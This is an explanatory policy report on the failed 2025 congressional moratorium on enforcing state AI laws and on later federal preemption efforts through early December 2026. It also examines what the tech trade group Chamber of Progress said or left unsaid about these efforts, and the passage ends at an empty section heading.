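# Chamber of Progress and the 2025 Federal Moratorium on State AI Laws

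## What would the moratorium have done, and why did the Senate remove it?

In the spring of 2025, Chamber of Progress, a US technology trade group, had to take a side on a proposed ten-year moratorium on enforcing state and local artificial intelligence laws. House Republicans put the moratorium into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the tax and spending bill at the center of President Trump's agenda. The House passed the bill in May. The Senate removed the moratorium on July 1 by 99 votes to 1, three days before Trump signed the rest of the bill into law.

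The proposal was a form of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, federal law prevails where a state law conflicts with it or where Congress intends to regulate a whole field alone. Two supporters of the moratorium, Frazier and Thierer (2025), in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, classed it as express preemption because it would have named what states could not enforce. Zweifel-Keegan, in *Policy analysis*, distinguished it from ordinary preemption, which replaces state policy with federal policy. A moratorium only suspends state policy, so this one looked like a fallback for a Congress that had not agreed on a policy.

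The moratorium's sponsors took the unusual step of putting it in a budget reconciliation bill. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, but a reconciliation bill needs only a simple majority, so in 2025 Republicans could pass one without any Democratic votes. However, the Byrd rule keeps provisions without a real budgetary purpose out of reconciliation bills. The *Summary of the Byrd Rule* from the House Rules Committee explains that a senator raises a point of order, the presiding officer relies on the Senate parliamentarian's advice, and an offending provision is removed unless 60 senators vote to waive the rule. A provision can fail because it has no effect on the budget, or because its effect is "merely incidental" to its main purpose. A ban on enforcing state laws does not obviously spend or save federal money, so much of the rewriting between May and July was done to make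 the moratorium look like a budget item.

### What the House text barred

Section 43201 of the House bill provided $500 million for the Commerce Department to modernize federal computer systems with commercial AI, and subsection (c) contained the moratorium. Bracy reports in *Proposed federal moratorium on US state-level AI regulation passes House committee* that Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chaired the Energy and Commerce Committee, defended the moratorium as a way to protect that investment from state laws. Zweifel-Keegan predicted that critics would find the link contrived.

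The House-passed text, reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI legislation as *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025), would have barred states and localities for ten years from enforcing any existing or new law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. The definitions were broad. An automated decision system, for example, was any computational process, including plain statistical modeling, that produced a score, classification or recommendation to "materially influence or replace" a human decision.

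Under the moratorium's exceptions, states could still enforce laws whose main purpose and effect was to remove legal obstacles to AI or to speed up permits and procurement for it. They could enforce requirements that federal law also imposed, and requirements in "generally applicable" laws that treated AI the same way as other systems with comparable functions. They could charge reasonable, cost-based fees if those fees also treated AI the same way as comparable systems. They could also enforce any provision whose violation carried a criminal penalty.

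Colorado's AI Act, which Governor Jared Polis signed in 2024, shows what the ban would probably have caught. The act places duties on companies that build or use "high-risk" AI systems, the kind that weigh heavily in decisions such as hiring or lending. Those duties fall on AI and not on other software, so they fit none of the exceptions, and supporters and opponents alike expected the moratorium to stop the state from enforcing them. (Polis backed the moratorium anyway. A spokesman said it would give Congress a chance to work out a national solution.)

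A state's general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, by contrast, covers a false claim whether a salesman or a chatbot makes it. Zweifel-Keegan and the law firm Kelley Drye thought the moratorium's exceptions would probably spare such laws. Frazier and Thierer noted that the Massachusetts attorney general had already advised in 2024 that the state's existing consumer protection law applied to AI. Daniel Pietragallo, a former Colorado enforcement lawyer whom Bracy quotes, suggested that a state might get around the moratorium by pursuing some of the conduct that the AI Act covers as an unfair practice and leaving the words "automated decision making" out of the complaint.

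Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) did not trust any of this, because the House text joined its three conditions for escaping the ban with "and". *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws* (Hendrix, 2025) includes his argument alongside seven other contributions. On an ordinary reading, a law had to clear the way for AI, impose no special burdens on AI, and charge only fair fees. Legislators don't write consumer protection statutes to clear the way for AI, so those statutes would fail the first condition and fall under the ban. The drafters revised the section before the House vote but kept the "and", which Venzke took as a hint that it was deliberate.

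The literal text supports Venzke. But that reading gives the clause on generally applicable laws almost no effect, and courts often presume that Congress does not displace the states' traditional powers unless it clearly means to. The supporters' reading might well have won after some years of litigation. Even then, there would have been a problem that Justin Brookman of Consumer Reports raised in Hendrix's collection and that better punctuation would not have fixed. There may be no non-AI system with "comparable functions" to compare with a realistic deepfake or a self-driving car.

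Most of the 19 states with comprehensive privacy statutes had special provisions on automated decisions. Zweifel-Keegan expected the moratorium to freeze those provisions and leave the rest of the statutes in force. Steve Elkins, the legislator who wrote Minnesota's privacy law, told the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, that the law's profiling rules would probably be frozen even though they never mention artificial intelligence.

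The House text put no federal rules in place of the state laws it froze, as supporters intended. Frazier and Thierer argued that existing law already covered many of the alleged harms, and they cited the Telecommunications Act of 1996 and the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 as cases in which Congress limited state action without creating a new regulatory regime. Before the moratorium appeared, they had called for a "learning period" in case Congress could not pass AI rules. The reconciliation process also discouraged federal rules, because new duties for AI companies could themselves have been challenged under the Byrd rule.

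The precedents are weaker than they look. Alvarez (2025) points out in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* that the 1998 act dealt with one well-defined activity, taxation, whereas the moratorium covered employment, health care, housing and elections. The moratorium also raised a constitutional doubt because it came without federal rules. Under the anti-commandeering principle, which courts draw from the Tenth Amendment, Congress may regulate people and companies but may not give orders to state legislatures. Omer Tene, a partner at the law firm Goodwin, told Bracy that the moratorium was in tension with that principle as the Supreme Court applied it in *Murphy v. NCAA*, a case about sports betting. Hung (2026) develops a similar objection at length in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, but no court ever had to settle the question.

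### From the House to the Senate

The Energy and Commerce Committee published its draft on May 11, 2025 and approved it on May 14 by 29 votes to 24, after Democrats tried to remove the moratorium. Before the floor vote, the drafters added the phrase about interstate commerce and the exception for criminal penalties. A committee spokesperson told the IAPP that these changes followed talks with consumer protection groups, and that one concern was enforcing laws on child sexual abuse material. The full House passed the bill on May 22 by 215 to 214. The vote is weak evidence of the House's view of AI, since taxes and spending took up nearly all the attention.

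The Byrd rule forced a rewrite in the Senate. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, released a version in early June that turned the ban into a condition on federal money. The bill would add $500 million to BEAD, a broadband grant program, partly for AI infrastructure, and a state that wanted a share would have to stop enforcing its AI laws for ten years. The new text called this a "temporary pause". Alvarez notes that it also dropped the House's exception for criminal laws.

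The BEAD broadband program already held $42.45 billion, and the parliamentarian asked whether a state that kept its AI laws would lose access to the new $500 million or to the whole fund. The committee specified that it meant only the new money, and the parliamentarian then let the provision stand, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. In *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, Arnold and Bullock (2025), lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, still read the text as reaching all $42.45 billion and as letting private companies sue to block a state's AI law. If they were right, a state that had already counted on its broadband grant had very little choice about accepting the moratorium.

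By this time state officials had been writing to Congress for weeks. In May, forty attorneys general from both parties warned that the ban would be "wholly destructive of reasonable state efforts" against known harms. A letter from 260 state lawmakers representing all 50 states followed on June 3. MacKenzie's *State Lawmakers Urge Congress to Drop AI Law Preemption* counts 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent among them. The lawmakers argued that the ban would halt laws on consumer transparency and protections for artists, and would leave states unable to respond as the technology changed. On June 26, six associations of state, county and city officials also wrote, including NASCIO (2025), which represents the states' chief information officers. They opposed the ban, and they also opposed the broadband condition because rural and underserved areas depend most on that money.

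A day later, seventeen Republican governors (2025) sent the letter that probably hurt Cruz most. They praised Trump's bill and endorsed his aim of American dominance in AI, but asked Congress to strip out this one provision. They listed state laws they wanted to keep, such as Arkansas's ban on sexually explicit AI images of real people and Utah's requirement that companies disclose when customers are dealing with AI. They did not want to wait for "as-yet-unwritten regulations" from Congress. Bill Lee of Tennessee was one of the signers.

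Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, had doubted the moratorium since May. Tennessee's 2024 ELVIS Act protects musicians against unauthorized copies of their voices. On June 29, Blackburn and Cruz agreed on a compromise that would shorten the moratorium from ten years to five, keep the broadband condition, and let states still enforce general laws on unfair practices, children's online safety, child sexual abuse material, and a person's name, image and voice. Those laws could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI.

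The same evening, Arnold and Bullock (2025) argued in *The AI Moratorium* that this last phrase would probably undo the exemption Blackburn wanted, because the burden of the ELVIS Act falls almost entirely on AI companies. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who supported the moratorium, thought the new text made protection for such laws more likely. In December, Bullock (2025) found in *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* that experts still disagreed on what a generally applicable law is, with the ELVIS Act as one of the hard cases.

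Blackburn abandoned the deal late on June 30. She said there were "problems with the language" and that the provision could let large technology companies continue to exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives". She and Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, offered an amendment to strike the whole provision. The Senate adopted it at 4:24 a.m. on July 1, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting against it (Senate Daily Press Gallery, 2025).

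### How to read the 99–1 vote

The margin overstates the opposition. Cruz himself voted to strike the moratorium. After the deal collapsed, he suggested adopting Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, which records no names, but Blackburn asked for a roll call, as Axios (2025) reported. Senators therefore went on record about a provision that its own sponsor had given up, and those who still liked the idea had little to gain by voting to keep it. Bernie Moreno of Ohio, for example, wanted one set of federal rules instead of 50 state ones in May, according to Brown and O'Brien (2025) in *Trump’s ‘big, beautiful’ bill could block states from regulating AI*, but in July he was among the 99 who voted to strike. Tillis's vote doesn't clearly show support for the moratorium either, since he opposed the budget bill as a whole.

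Blackburn was open to preemption, but she wanted Congress to pass federal protections for children and for privacy before overriding the states. She had taken much the same position at a hearing in May.

Before the deal fell apart, the five-year moratorium was perhaps one senator away from surviving the night. Party-line votes that night split 47 to 53, so if every Democrat voted to strike the moratorium, four Republicans were enough for a majority. Andrews, in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*, counts four Republican senators who had opposed it openly from the start, including Blackburn. With Blackburn on Cruz's side, the amendment to strike it would have failed on a 50–50 tie. Brown and O'Brien (2025), in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, report Cruz's later claim that the compromise could have "passed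 easily". "Easily" is an overstatement, because another Republican might have followed the governors, and the bill still had to go back to the House, where Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia and others were refusing to back a final version with the AI language in it.

Alvarez, who opposes preemption and writes for the Center for American Progress (a think tank, not to be confused with Chamber of Progress), blames the failure on bad drafting and the awkward workarounds that reconciliation required, and denies that nearly all senators object to overriding state AI laws. That denial seems right, but the explanation for the failure leaves out too much. The governors and Blackburn also objected to the substance of the moratorium, because states would lose protections and get nothing federal in exchange. After the vote, Guthrie still hoped for "state preemption in the end", according to Inside Privacy,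 a law firm's blog. Outside reconciliation, though, a new attempt would need 60 votes in the Senate, and therefore some Democrats.

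## What is Chamber of Progress, and what did it say about the moratorium?

Chamber of Progress courts Democrats on behalf of the technology industry, so it would have been a natural ally for anyone seeking Democratic votes. No statement by the group for or against the moratorium has been found from May through July 2025, but its Medium page and federal lobbying reports have not been checked and may contain one. The evidence so far consists of a television interview, some social media posts, and information about the group's funders and usual positions.

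### A tech lobby aimed at Democrats

Adam Kovacevich founded Chamber of Progress in November 2020 and announced it the following March. He had worked for Democrats on Capitol Hill before running policy and external affairs at Google and government relations at the scooter company Lime. Axios' *Google alum launches new progressive tech coalition* (2021) described the group as a center-left coalition that would push for policies the tech industry supports, long after the industry's friendly relations with Washington under Obama had ended. Kovacevich likewise told The Hill that the industry's "political honeymoon is over", according to the business news site PYMNTS.

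Chamber of Progress launched with backing from Amazon, Facebook, Google, Twitter, Uber, Grubhub, Lime, DoorDash, Instacart, Waymo and Zillow. Google, Amazon and Facebook (now Meta) build their own AI models, and Waymo's driverless cars depend on AI. Most of the others are better described as users of AI. They would still have had a stake in the moratorium, because its broad definition of automated decision systems probably covered the software that matches Uber drivers with riders and the software that estimates house prices on Zillow.

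Later backers included Apple, Lyft and StubHub. The group does not disclose how much each company pays. In October 2025, Chamber of Progress still called Waymo a partner, and Bloomberg Law's *Big Tech Group Urges Trump to Intervene in AI Copyright Suits* (2025) still described the group as backed by Big Tech companies. It had five employees in 2021 and has since expanded into the European Union, the United Kingdom and Canada.

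Chamber of Progress has taken some positions that any Democratic group might take, such as supporting two voting rights bills and higher corporate taxes to help pay for President Biden's infrastructure plan. It has mostly sided with its partner companies on issues closer to their business. It opposed efforts in California to reclassify rideshare and delivery drivers as employees, and it fought a package of antitrust bills in the House in 2021. When Amazon workers in Alabama voted against a union that year, the group called the result a "progressive story".

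Critics say Chamber of Progress is progressive in name only. Sarah Miller of the American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns against corporate monopolies, called it an "astroturf group", meaning a corporate campaign presented as a grassroots one. Jane Chung of the consumer group Public Citizen called it a front for corporate interests. Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, said it was really "the tech companies' Chamber of Commerce". In 2021 Politico obtained an email in which a Google employee asked colleagues to help the group fill a job and said Google was in regular contact with it.

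The group's description of itself in National Law Review's *Chamber of Progress* is the closest thing to a reply. The group says that its corporate partners "do not have a vote on or veto over our positions", that it does not speak for individual companies, and that it keeps to its principles when partners disagree.

This answers only part of the charge, because companies don't need a formal veto over a group that depends on their money. They can stop paying. But "front group" suggests concealment, and Chamber of Progress openly calls itself a tech industry coalition and names its partners. The critics have a stronger case when they question the word "progressive". The group's corporate tax position is a fair counterexample, but its positions on gig work, antitrust and unions put it at odds with much of the left on issues where its partners had the most money at stake.

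### What it did between May and July 2025

On June 3, twelve days after the House passed the budget bill, Kovacevich appeared in ABC News' *House Republicans propose 10-year ban on state AI regulations in budget bill* (2025). The video's caption describes his subject as "the impact of no federal artificial intelligence regulations" on the technology's future. That subject could fit either an argument that states should wait for Congress or a warning against leaving nobody in charge, so the caption doesn't establish whether he backed the ten-year text, a shorter pause or only preemption in principle, or whether he wanted federal rules in return.

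The day after the Senate removed the moratorium, Chamber of Progress congratulated Denmark on Bluesky for taking over the presidency of the Council of the European Union. Its posts over the next three weeks covered European AI rules, cryptocurrency, copyright and British competition policy, but did not mention the Senate vote. This omission is hard to interpret. The group may have wanted to avoid discussing a 99-to-1 defeat, or it may never have been much involved.

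Two of the July posts give some idea of how Chamber of Progress thinks about AI rules. On July 10 it welcomed "efforts to streamline AI regulations across the EU" but worried that businesses would not have enough time to comply with them. The group seems to prefer one set of rules to many, which is the usual starting point for preemption. But the EU already had rules to streamline, and the House moratorium would not have created any, so the post is poor evidence of the group's view of the House text.

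On July 21 it attacked a bill from Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, that would have barred AI companies from training on copyrighted works and let individuals sue over it. The group called this "a direct attack on the principle of fair use", the doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's permission. So whatever federal AI rules it might have wanted, it did not want that one. (Hawley had also been among the Republicans trying to strip the moratorium from the budget bill.)

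### The trouble with a Republican vehicle

Supporting the moratorium would have been awkward for Chamber of Progress, which most needs to persuade Democrats. Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* (2025) reported that Democrats were united against the tax bill containing it. Even California's House Democrats, many of whom have technology companies in or near their districts, warned in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Matsui that a ten-year hold on state enforcement, "especially without federal alternatives", would expose Americans to a growing list of harms.

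Maria Cantwell was harsher, calling the Blackburn–Cruz compromise "just another giveaway to tech companies" and the moratorium "Section 230 on steroids", according to the IAPP. Section 230 is the 1996 provision that protects online platforms from most liability for what their users post, and Chamber of Progress opposes repealing or weakening it.

Some Democrats were still open to federal AI law. After the vote, Cantwell said in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* that she looked forward to working on a national framework. Bracy had found a Democratic governor, Jared Polis of Colorado, who backed the moratorium itself as a way to give Congress time. Chamber of Progress could have made the same case without endorsing anything else in Trump's bill.

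Democrats had also recently helped the industry defeat a state AI bill. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required the largest AI developers to guard against catastrophic risks, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it under pressure from the industry and from prominent Democrats including Nancy Pelosi. A political consultant quoted in Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* argued that the moratorium would make it harder for national Democrats to speak out against any state AI bill, because Ted Cruz was its public face and it was packaged with Trump's priorities. The consultant was advising opponents of the moratorium and had an interest in calling it a blunder. Still, the argument seems right to the extent that opposing a single state bill had become easier to confuse with supporting Cruz.

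When the House passed two cryptocurrency bills on July 17, Chamber of Progress announced a "BIG WIN" and counted more than 70 "pro-innovation Dems" voting for one bill and more than 100 for the other. These bills were easier for Democrats to support than the moratorium because they set federal rules for an industry and didn't require a vote for Trump's tax cuts.

The group has, however, asked a Republican administration for help. Bloomberg Law reported that in October 2025 it urged Trump to issue an executive order directing the Justice and Commerce Departments to oppose large class actions in AI copyright cases. So partisanship alone would probably not have kept it from supporting the moratorium.

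### What other trade groups asked for

Other organizations' positions are much better documented. On June 9, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), the country's main business lobby and unrelated to Chamber of Progress, published a letter in which a coalition of associations said they "strongly support" the ten-year moratorium and warned of a growing patchwork of state laws. According to Bloomberg Government, companies largely left the lobbying to associations such as the U.S. Chamber and INCOMPAS, a technology and telecommunications group. The article doesn't mention Chamber of Progress, but it named these associations only as examples, so the omission isn't strong evidence that the group didn't lobby.

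TechNet, whose members include OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon and Anthropic, had asked for a narrower moratorium earlier in the year. In its comments on Trump's AI Action Plan, which Obsolete quotes, it suggested a moratorium on state legislation about developing frontier models, the most advanced AI systems, "until national standards are adopted". TechNet's proposal differed from the House text in two ways that would matter to a Democrat. It would have left alone state laws on how employers or landlords use AI, and it would have ended when Congress adopted standards, whereas the House moratorium had a fixed ten-year term.

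The big AI companies among Chamber of Progress's launch partners asked for different things. In its comments on the plan, Google requested preemption together with a national framework for frontier models. Meta wanted to override state laws that conflicted with the administration's agenda. Amazon complained of a "growing patchwork" but did not explicitly request preemption. By June, a lobbyist for all three companies and Microsoft was pushing for the moratorium, according to a Financial Times report cited by Obsolete. A tech lobbyist who opposed the moratorium told Obsolete that "they all wanted it", but that the wider industry had avoided asking for it directly for fear of looking greedy.

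Based on its partners' lobbying, it is reasonable to guess that Chamber of Progress leaned toward preemption. It is riskier to guess that it supported the ten-year text, because a group and its partners can disagree. For example, Anthropic belonged to TechNet, which wanted a moratorium of some kind, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called the House version "far too blunt an instrument".

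## What did the group say about later attempts to override state AI laws?

After the Senate's 99–1 vote, supporters of preemption tried again through the annual defense bill, an executive order, and proposals for a national AI law. Chamber of Progress has no known statement for or against any of these attempts. On related subjects, the group criticized state lawmakers in August 2025, and in November 2026 it asked the next Congress to set AI safety standards.

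In August, Kouri Marshall, the group's director of state government relations, said in Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025), "Lawmakers should be inviting innovation, not driving it away from the state." The article reported that OpenAI, Meta and Google were pressing the White House and Congress to block state rules after five states, including Texas and California, passed significant AI laws. It also listed Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large AI investments, among the group's members.

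Marshall's remark was about state lawmakers, and asking them to choose lighter rules implies that they will still have a choice. In that setting, though, the remark looks like support for preemption, and a trade group can want both lighter state laws and a federal override.

### The defense bill

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) sets defense policy each year. Congress almost always passes it, so members often try to attach unrelated measures. Attaching preemption to it would have avoided the Byrd rule, but the combined bill would have needed support from some Senate Democrats.

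Alvarez dates the first reports of the plan to November 17, 2025. MacKenzie writes in *Last-Minute AI Law Preemption May Sneak into the NDAA* that House Majority Leader Steve Scalise of Louisiana led it. MacKenzie works for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that opposed the plan, and pointed out that neither chamber had put preemption in the defense bill it had already passed. Scalise had published no text, so the public didn't know which state laws the measure would cover or for how long.

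Several versions were circulating privately, ranging from limited preemption to language mirroring California's major new AI law, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. That law, SB 53, requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. A federal copy would have given the public some national protection in exchange for the lost state laws, something the House moratorium didn't do. "Preemption in the NDAA" could therefore mean different things that month, and a trade group might have liked one version and disliked another.

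Axios called the effort a long shot, partly because the leaders of the Armed Services committees were wary of putting AI provisions in their bill. Scalise eventually announced that the bill would not include preemption. MacKenzie's *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA* attributes this to a backlash from state lawmakers, parents, faith leaders, unions and others. ARI had campaigned against the measure, so it had some reason to play up the backlash. The committee leaders' reluctance would have been a serious obstacle anyway.

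Chamber of Progress may have lobbied on one of the private drafts without saying so publicly. Its quarterly lobbying reports might show whether it worked on the issue, but they are less likely to show which side it took, because the law requires lobbyists to list the issues they worked on but not their positions.

### The executive order of December 11, 2025

President Trump had a draft executive order while Scalise was looking for a deal, and he signed it after the attempt to use the defense bill failed. "We want one central source of approval," he said at the signing, according to a WIRED report quoted in ASIS International's *Trump Signs AI EO*.

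The order directs the attorney general to set up a litigation task force solely to challenge state AI laws, according to CSIS's *Targeting State AI Laws Undermines, Rather than Advances, U.S. Technology Leadership*. The task force can argue that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, is preempted by existing federal regulations, or is otherwise unlawful, according to ASIS International. The interstate commerce argument has been harder to win since 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California law on the sale of pork even though most of the affected farmers were in other states.

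The Commerce Department must publish an evaluation of state AI laws that identifies the "onerous" ones and refers some to the task force. It must also issue a notice that makes states with onerous laws ineligible for certain money from the BEAD broadband program. Other agencies may attach similar conditions to their discretionary grants after consulting Trump's special adviser for AI and crypto, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* (2025).

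The order's broadband condition revived Ted Cruz's idea from June 2025, and Cruz stood beside Trump at the signing. But Cruz had asked Congress to write the condition into law. The Constitution gives Congress the power to set the terms of federal grants, so a state that loses money under the order could sue, arguing that Commerce imposed a condition Congress never approved.

The order also requires the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must explain how the federal ban on deceptive practices applies to AI, and when that ban overrides state laws that would require changes to a model's truthful answers. The order also calls for a legislative proposal that Congress could pass.

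An executive order directs federal agencies and can't repeal a state law. A state law stays in force until Congress overrides it, an agency preempts it with a regulation that Congress has authorized, or a court blocks it. A legal briefing from that month, *New Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025), told organizations that the order "does not itself reset" their obligations. The briefing also cited a letter predicting that the courts would reject any agency's claim to preemptive power over AI.

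The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which has fought each federal preemption effort since the order, goes further, contending that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC is right about presidents acting alone, but its claim about agencies is too broad, because valid federal regulations override conflicting state laws. The FCC would still have to show that Congress gave it authority over AI models, and its governing statute is about communications.

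Six months later, the order had achieved little. On June 22, 2026, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) reported that Commerce had published neither its evaluation of state laws nor its notice on broadband funds. The FCC's 90-day period starts only once Commerce publishes the evaluation, so the FCC was waiting too. The FTC had not issued its statement either. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that month that states were regulating AI more than before.

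Nothing on record shows Chamber of Progress asking the president to override state AI laws, so it is unclear whether the group wanted him to act or preferred to leave the matter to Congress. It had no general objection to asking Trump for executive action, since it requested an executive order on AI copyright lawsuits in October 2025. But copyright is federal law, and that request was for the administration to take a side in private class actions, not to override the states.

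The "Chamber" that welcomed the order was the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, not Chamber of Progress. It praised Trump on the day of the signing, but said in *U.S. Chamber Applauds Efforts to Address Patchwork State AI Regulations* (2025) that it was "essential" for Congress to pass a federal framework to make a national policy permanent.

### The January letter

On January 28, 2026, 43 organizations asked Congress for a "targeted federal approach" that would temporarily preempt "certain" state AI laws. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, published the text as *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026). Chamber of Progress isn't on the full list of signers in Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026). Three other technology trade groups signed the letter: NetChoice, the Consumer Technology Association,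 and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA).

The letter's signers appeared to ask for less than the House moratorium. They described preemption as a way to give Congress time to write a national framework, and said existing laws would continue to apply in the meantime. But they did not name any state laws to override or give an end date for the preemption. The signers included Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, who had both supported the 2025 moratorium.

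Chamber of Progress has joined some of these organizations before. In August 2024, it signed a letter with R Street, NetChoice and five other groups asking Governor Newsom to veto SB 1047. Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024) called the bill "heavy-handed".

The 2026 letter praised Trump's "foresight", and most of its signers were conservative or libertarian groups. Chamber of Progress, which courts Democrats, may have declined to sign for those reasons even if it fully agreed with the letter's position on state laws. It may also have disagreed with the proposal or never been invited to sign. Because the group didn't sign, the letter isn't evidence that it supports preemption.

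### Proposals for a national law

The White House sent Congress its four-page legislative framework in March 2026. The framework asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", according to Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws*. States could still enforce laws against fraud and laws that protect children and consumers, decide where AI infrastructure goes, and set rules for their own use of AI.

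These exceptions answered some of the objections that had defeated the moratorium. But the phrase "undue burdens" revived a problem from the Blackburn–Cruz compromise, which had used nearly the same words. Lawyers had argued that those words could cancel the compromise's own exemptions. The effect would depend largely on how Congress defined the term.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, urged Congress on March 24 to turn the framework into law. He said companies needed certainty about how they could develop their products, and that this was "something that only Congress can provide", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s AI Advisers Urge Congress to Pass National Set of Rules* (2026). He came close to admitting that the December order could not provide that certainty.

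On June 4 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Two more Republicans and two more Democrats joined them, according to a Roll Call story republished on ArcaMax. The 269-page draft would create a federal framework for AI and limit what states could do. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026) invited comments from the public and interested groups before the sponsors formally introduced a bill.

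Section 121 of the draft would bar state and local laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* reports that the ban would not cover generally applicable laws, common-law remedies such as negligence suits, or rules on how companies deploy, offer or use AI. A state could still regulate an employer that screens job applicants with AI, which the House moratorium would probably have prevented. It probably could not require the developer of a frontier model to follow a particular safety procedure during training. Some laws would be hard to classify, since a rule about what a chatbot may tell children can force its developer to train it differently.

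The draft was therefore much narrower than the 2025 moratorium, and its preemption would last less than a third as long. It resembled the narrower moratorium that TechNet had requested in early 2025. Even so, Trahan had already drawn significant criticism over preemption before the release, and a safety group complained that the plan did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

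No public endorsement or criticism of this draft by Chamber of Progress has come to light, though the group may have sent comments privately. A statement on it would be more informative than one on any of the other attempts. Half the sponsors were Democrats, the text was public, and the sponsors were asking for comments. A supporter would not have had to defend Trump's tax bill or one of his executive orders.

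### After the midterms

By the fall of 2026 the argument had moved toward what Congress should require of AI companies, and whether states could require more. In September ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups asked Senate leaders for binding safety standards, mandatory independent audits, and a federal floor, meaning a national minimum that states may exceed. They warned against trading strong state laws for "weaker federal standards". (One signer was Demand Progress Action, which has no connection to Chamber of Progress.)

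CCIA wanted a single national rulebook for AI. In late November, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) described CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, as leading the industry side of a fight that tech companies had lost in the Senate and in Connecticut. The dispute continued on December 2, when a Utah lawmaker, a privacy advocate and an industry representative disagreed about preemption on a panel covered in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

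The Democrats' victory in the midterm elections made federal AI rules more likely to reach a vote. According to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), they planned many bills on AI and data centers for January 2027, when they take control of Congress. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026), Trahan argued that voters had backed AI guardrails and that Democrats could not wait until 2028 to deliver them.

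Two days after the election, Chamber of Progress called on the new Congress to set AI safety standards and hoped that Democrats would pay more attention to consumer protection and access to the benefits of technology, as Dille (2026) reported in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*. The House moratorium would not have set such standards.

A call for federal safety standards still leaves the group's view of state laws open. Congress could set those standards and let California go further, as ARI wants, or forbid California to add anything, as CCIA's single rulebook implies.

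It is not clear that the group had changed its mind since 2025. It has not publicly said how long preemption should last or which state laws it should override, so its positions on those points can't be compared from year to year. Its request for federal standards is more explicit than anything on record from 2025, but Kovacevich had already discussed the lack of federal AI rules in a television appearance in June of that year.

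## Does the argument about a patchwork of state laws hold up?

Chamber of Progress has made parts of the patchwork argument against particular state bills, but no known statement by the group uses it to defend the moratorium. The fullest version is in R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, a letter the group signed with seven other organizations and Neil Chilson. It opposed the RAISE Act, a New York bill on the safety of the most advanced AI models, on the grounds that the bill would make New York "a de facto national regulator for AI development" and create "potential conflicts with other state or federal frameworks". The signers also expected the bill's audits and tests to fall hardest on "upstart model developers". Kouri Marshall (2024) had raised a similar worry while Colorado was considering its AI Act, telling legislators that the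 act's disclosure duties would "discourage smaller platforms from exploring new approaches".

Adam Kovacevich sounded less worried about a patchwork in September 2024. He told Axios (2024) that companies were helping state legislators write model bills, that states often copied one another's bills, and that when they did, "company compliance isn't too difficult". If he is right, the number of state laws matters less than how much they differ.

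Supporters of the moratorium argued that states are passing many AI laws, that the laws conflict, that complying with them hurts small firms most, and that national rules would work better. Chamber of Progress has warned about the conflicts and the harm to small firms. Warnings about the number of laws came mainly from others, such as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, as did the conclusion that Congress should stop states from enforcing their laws.

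### How many laws?

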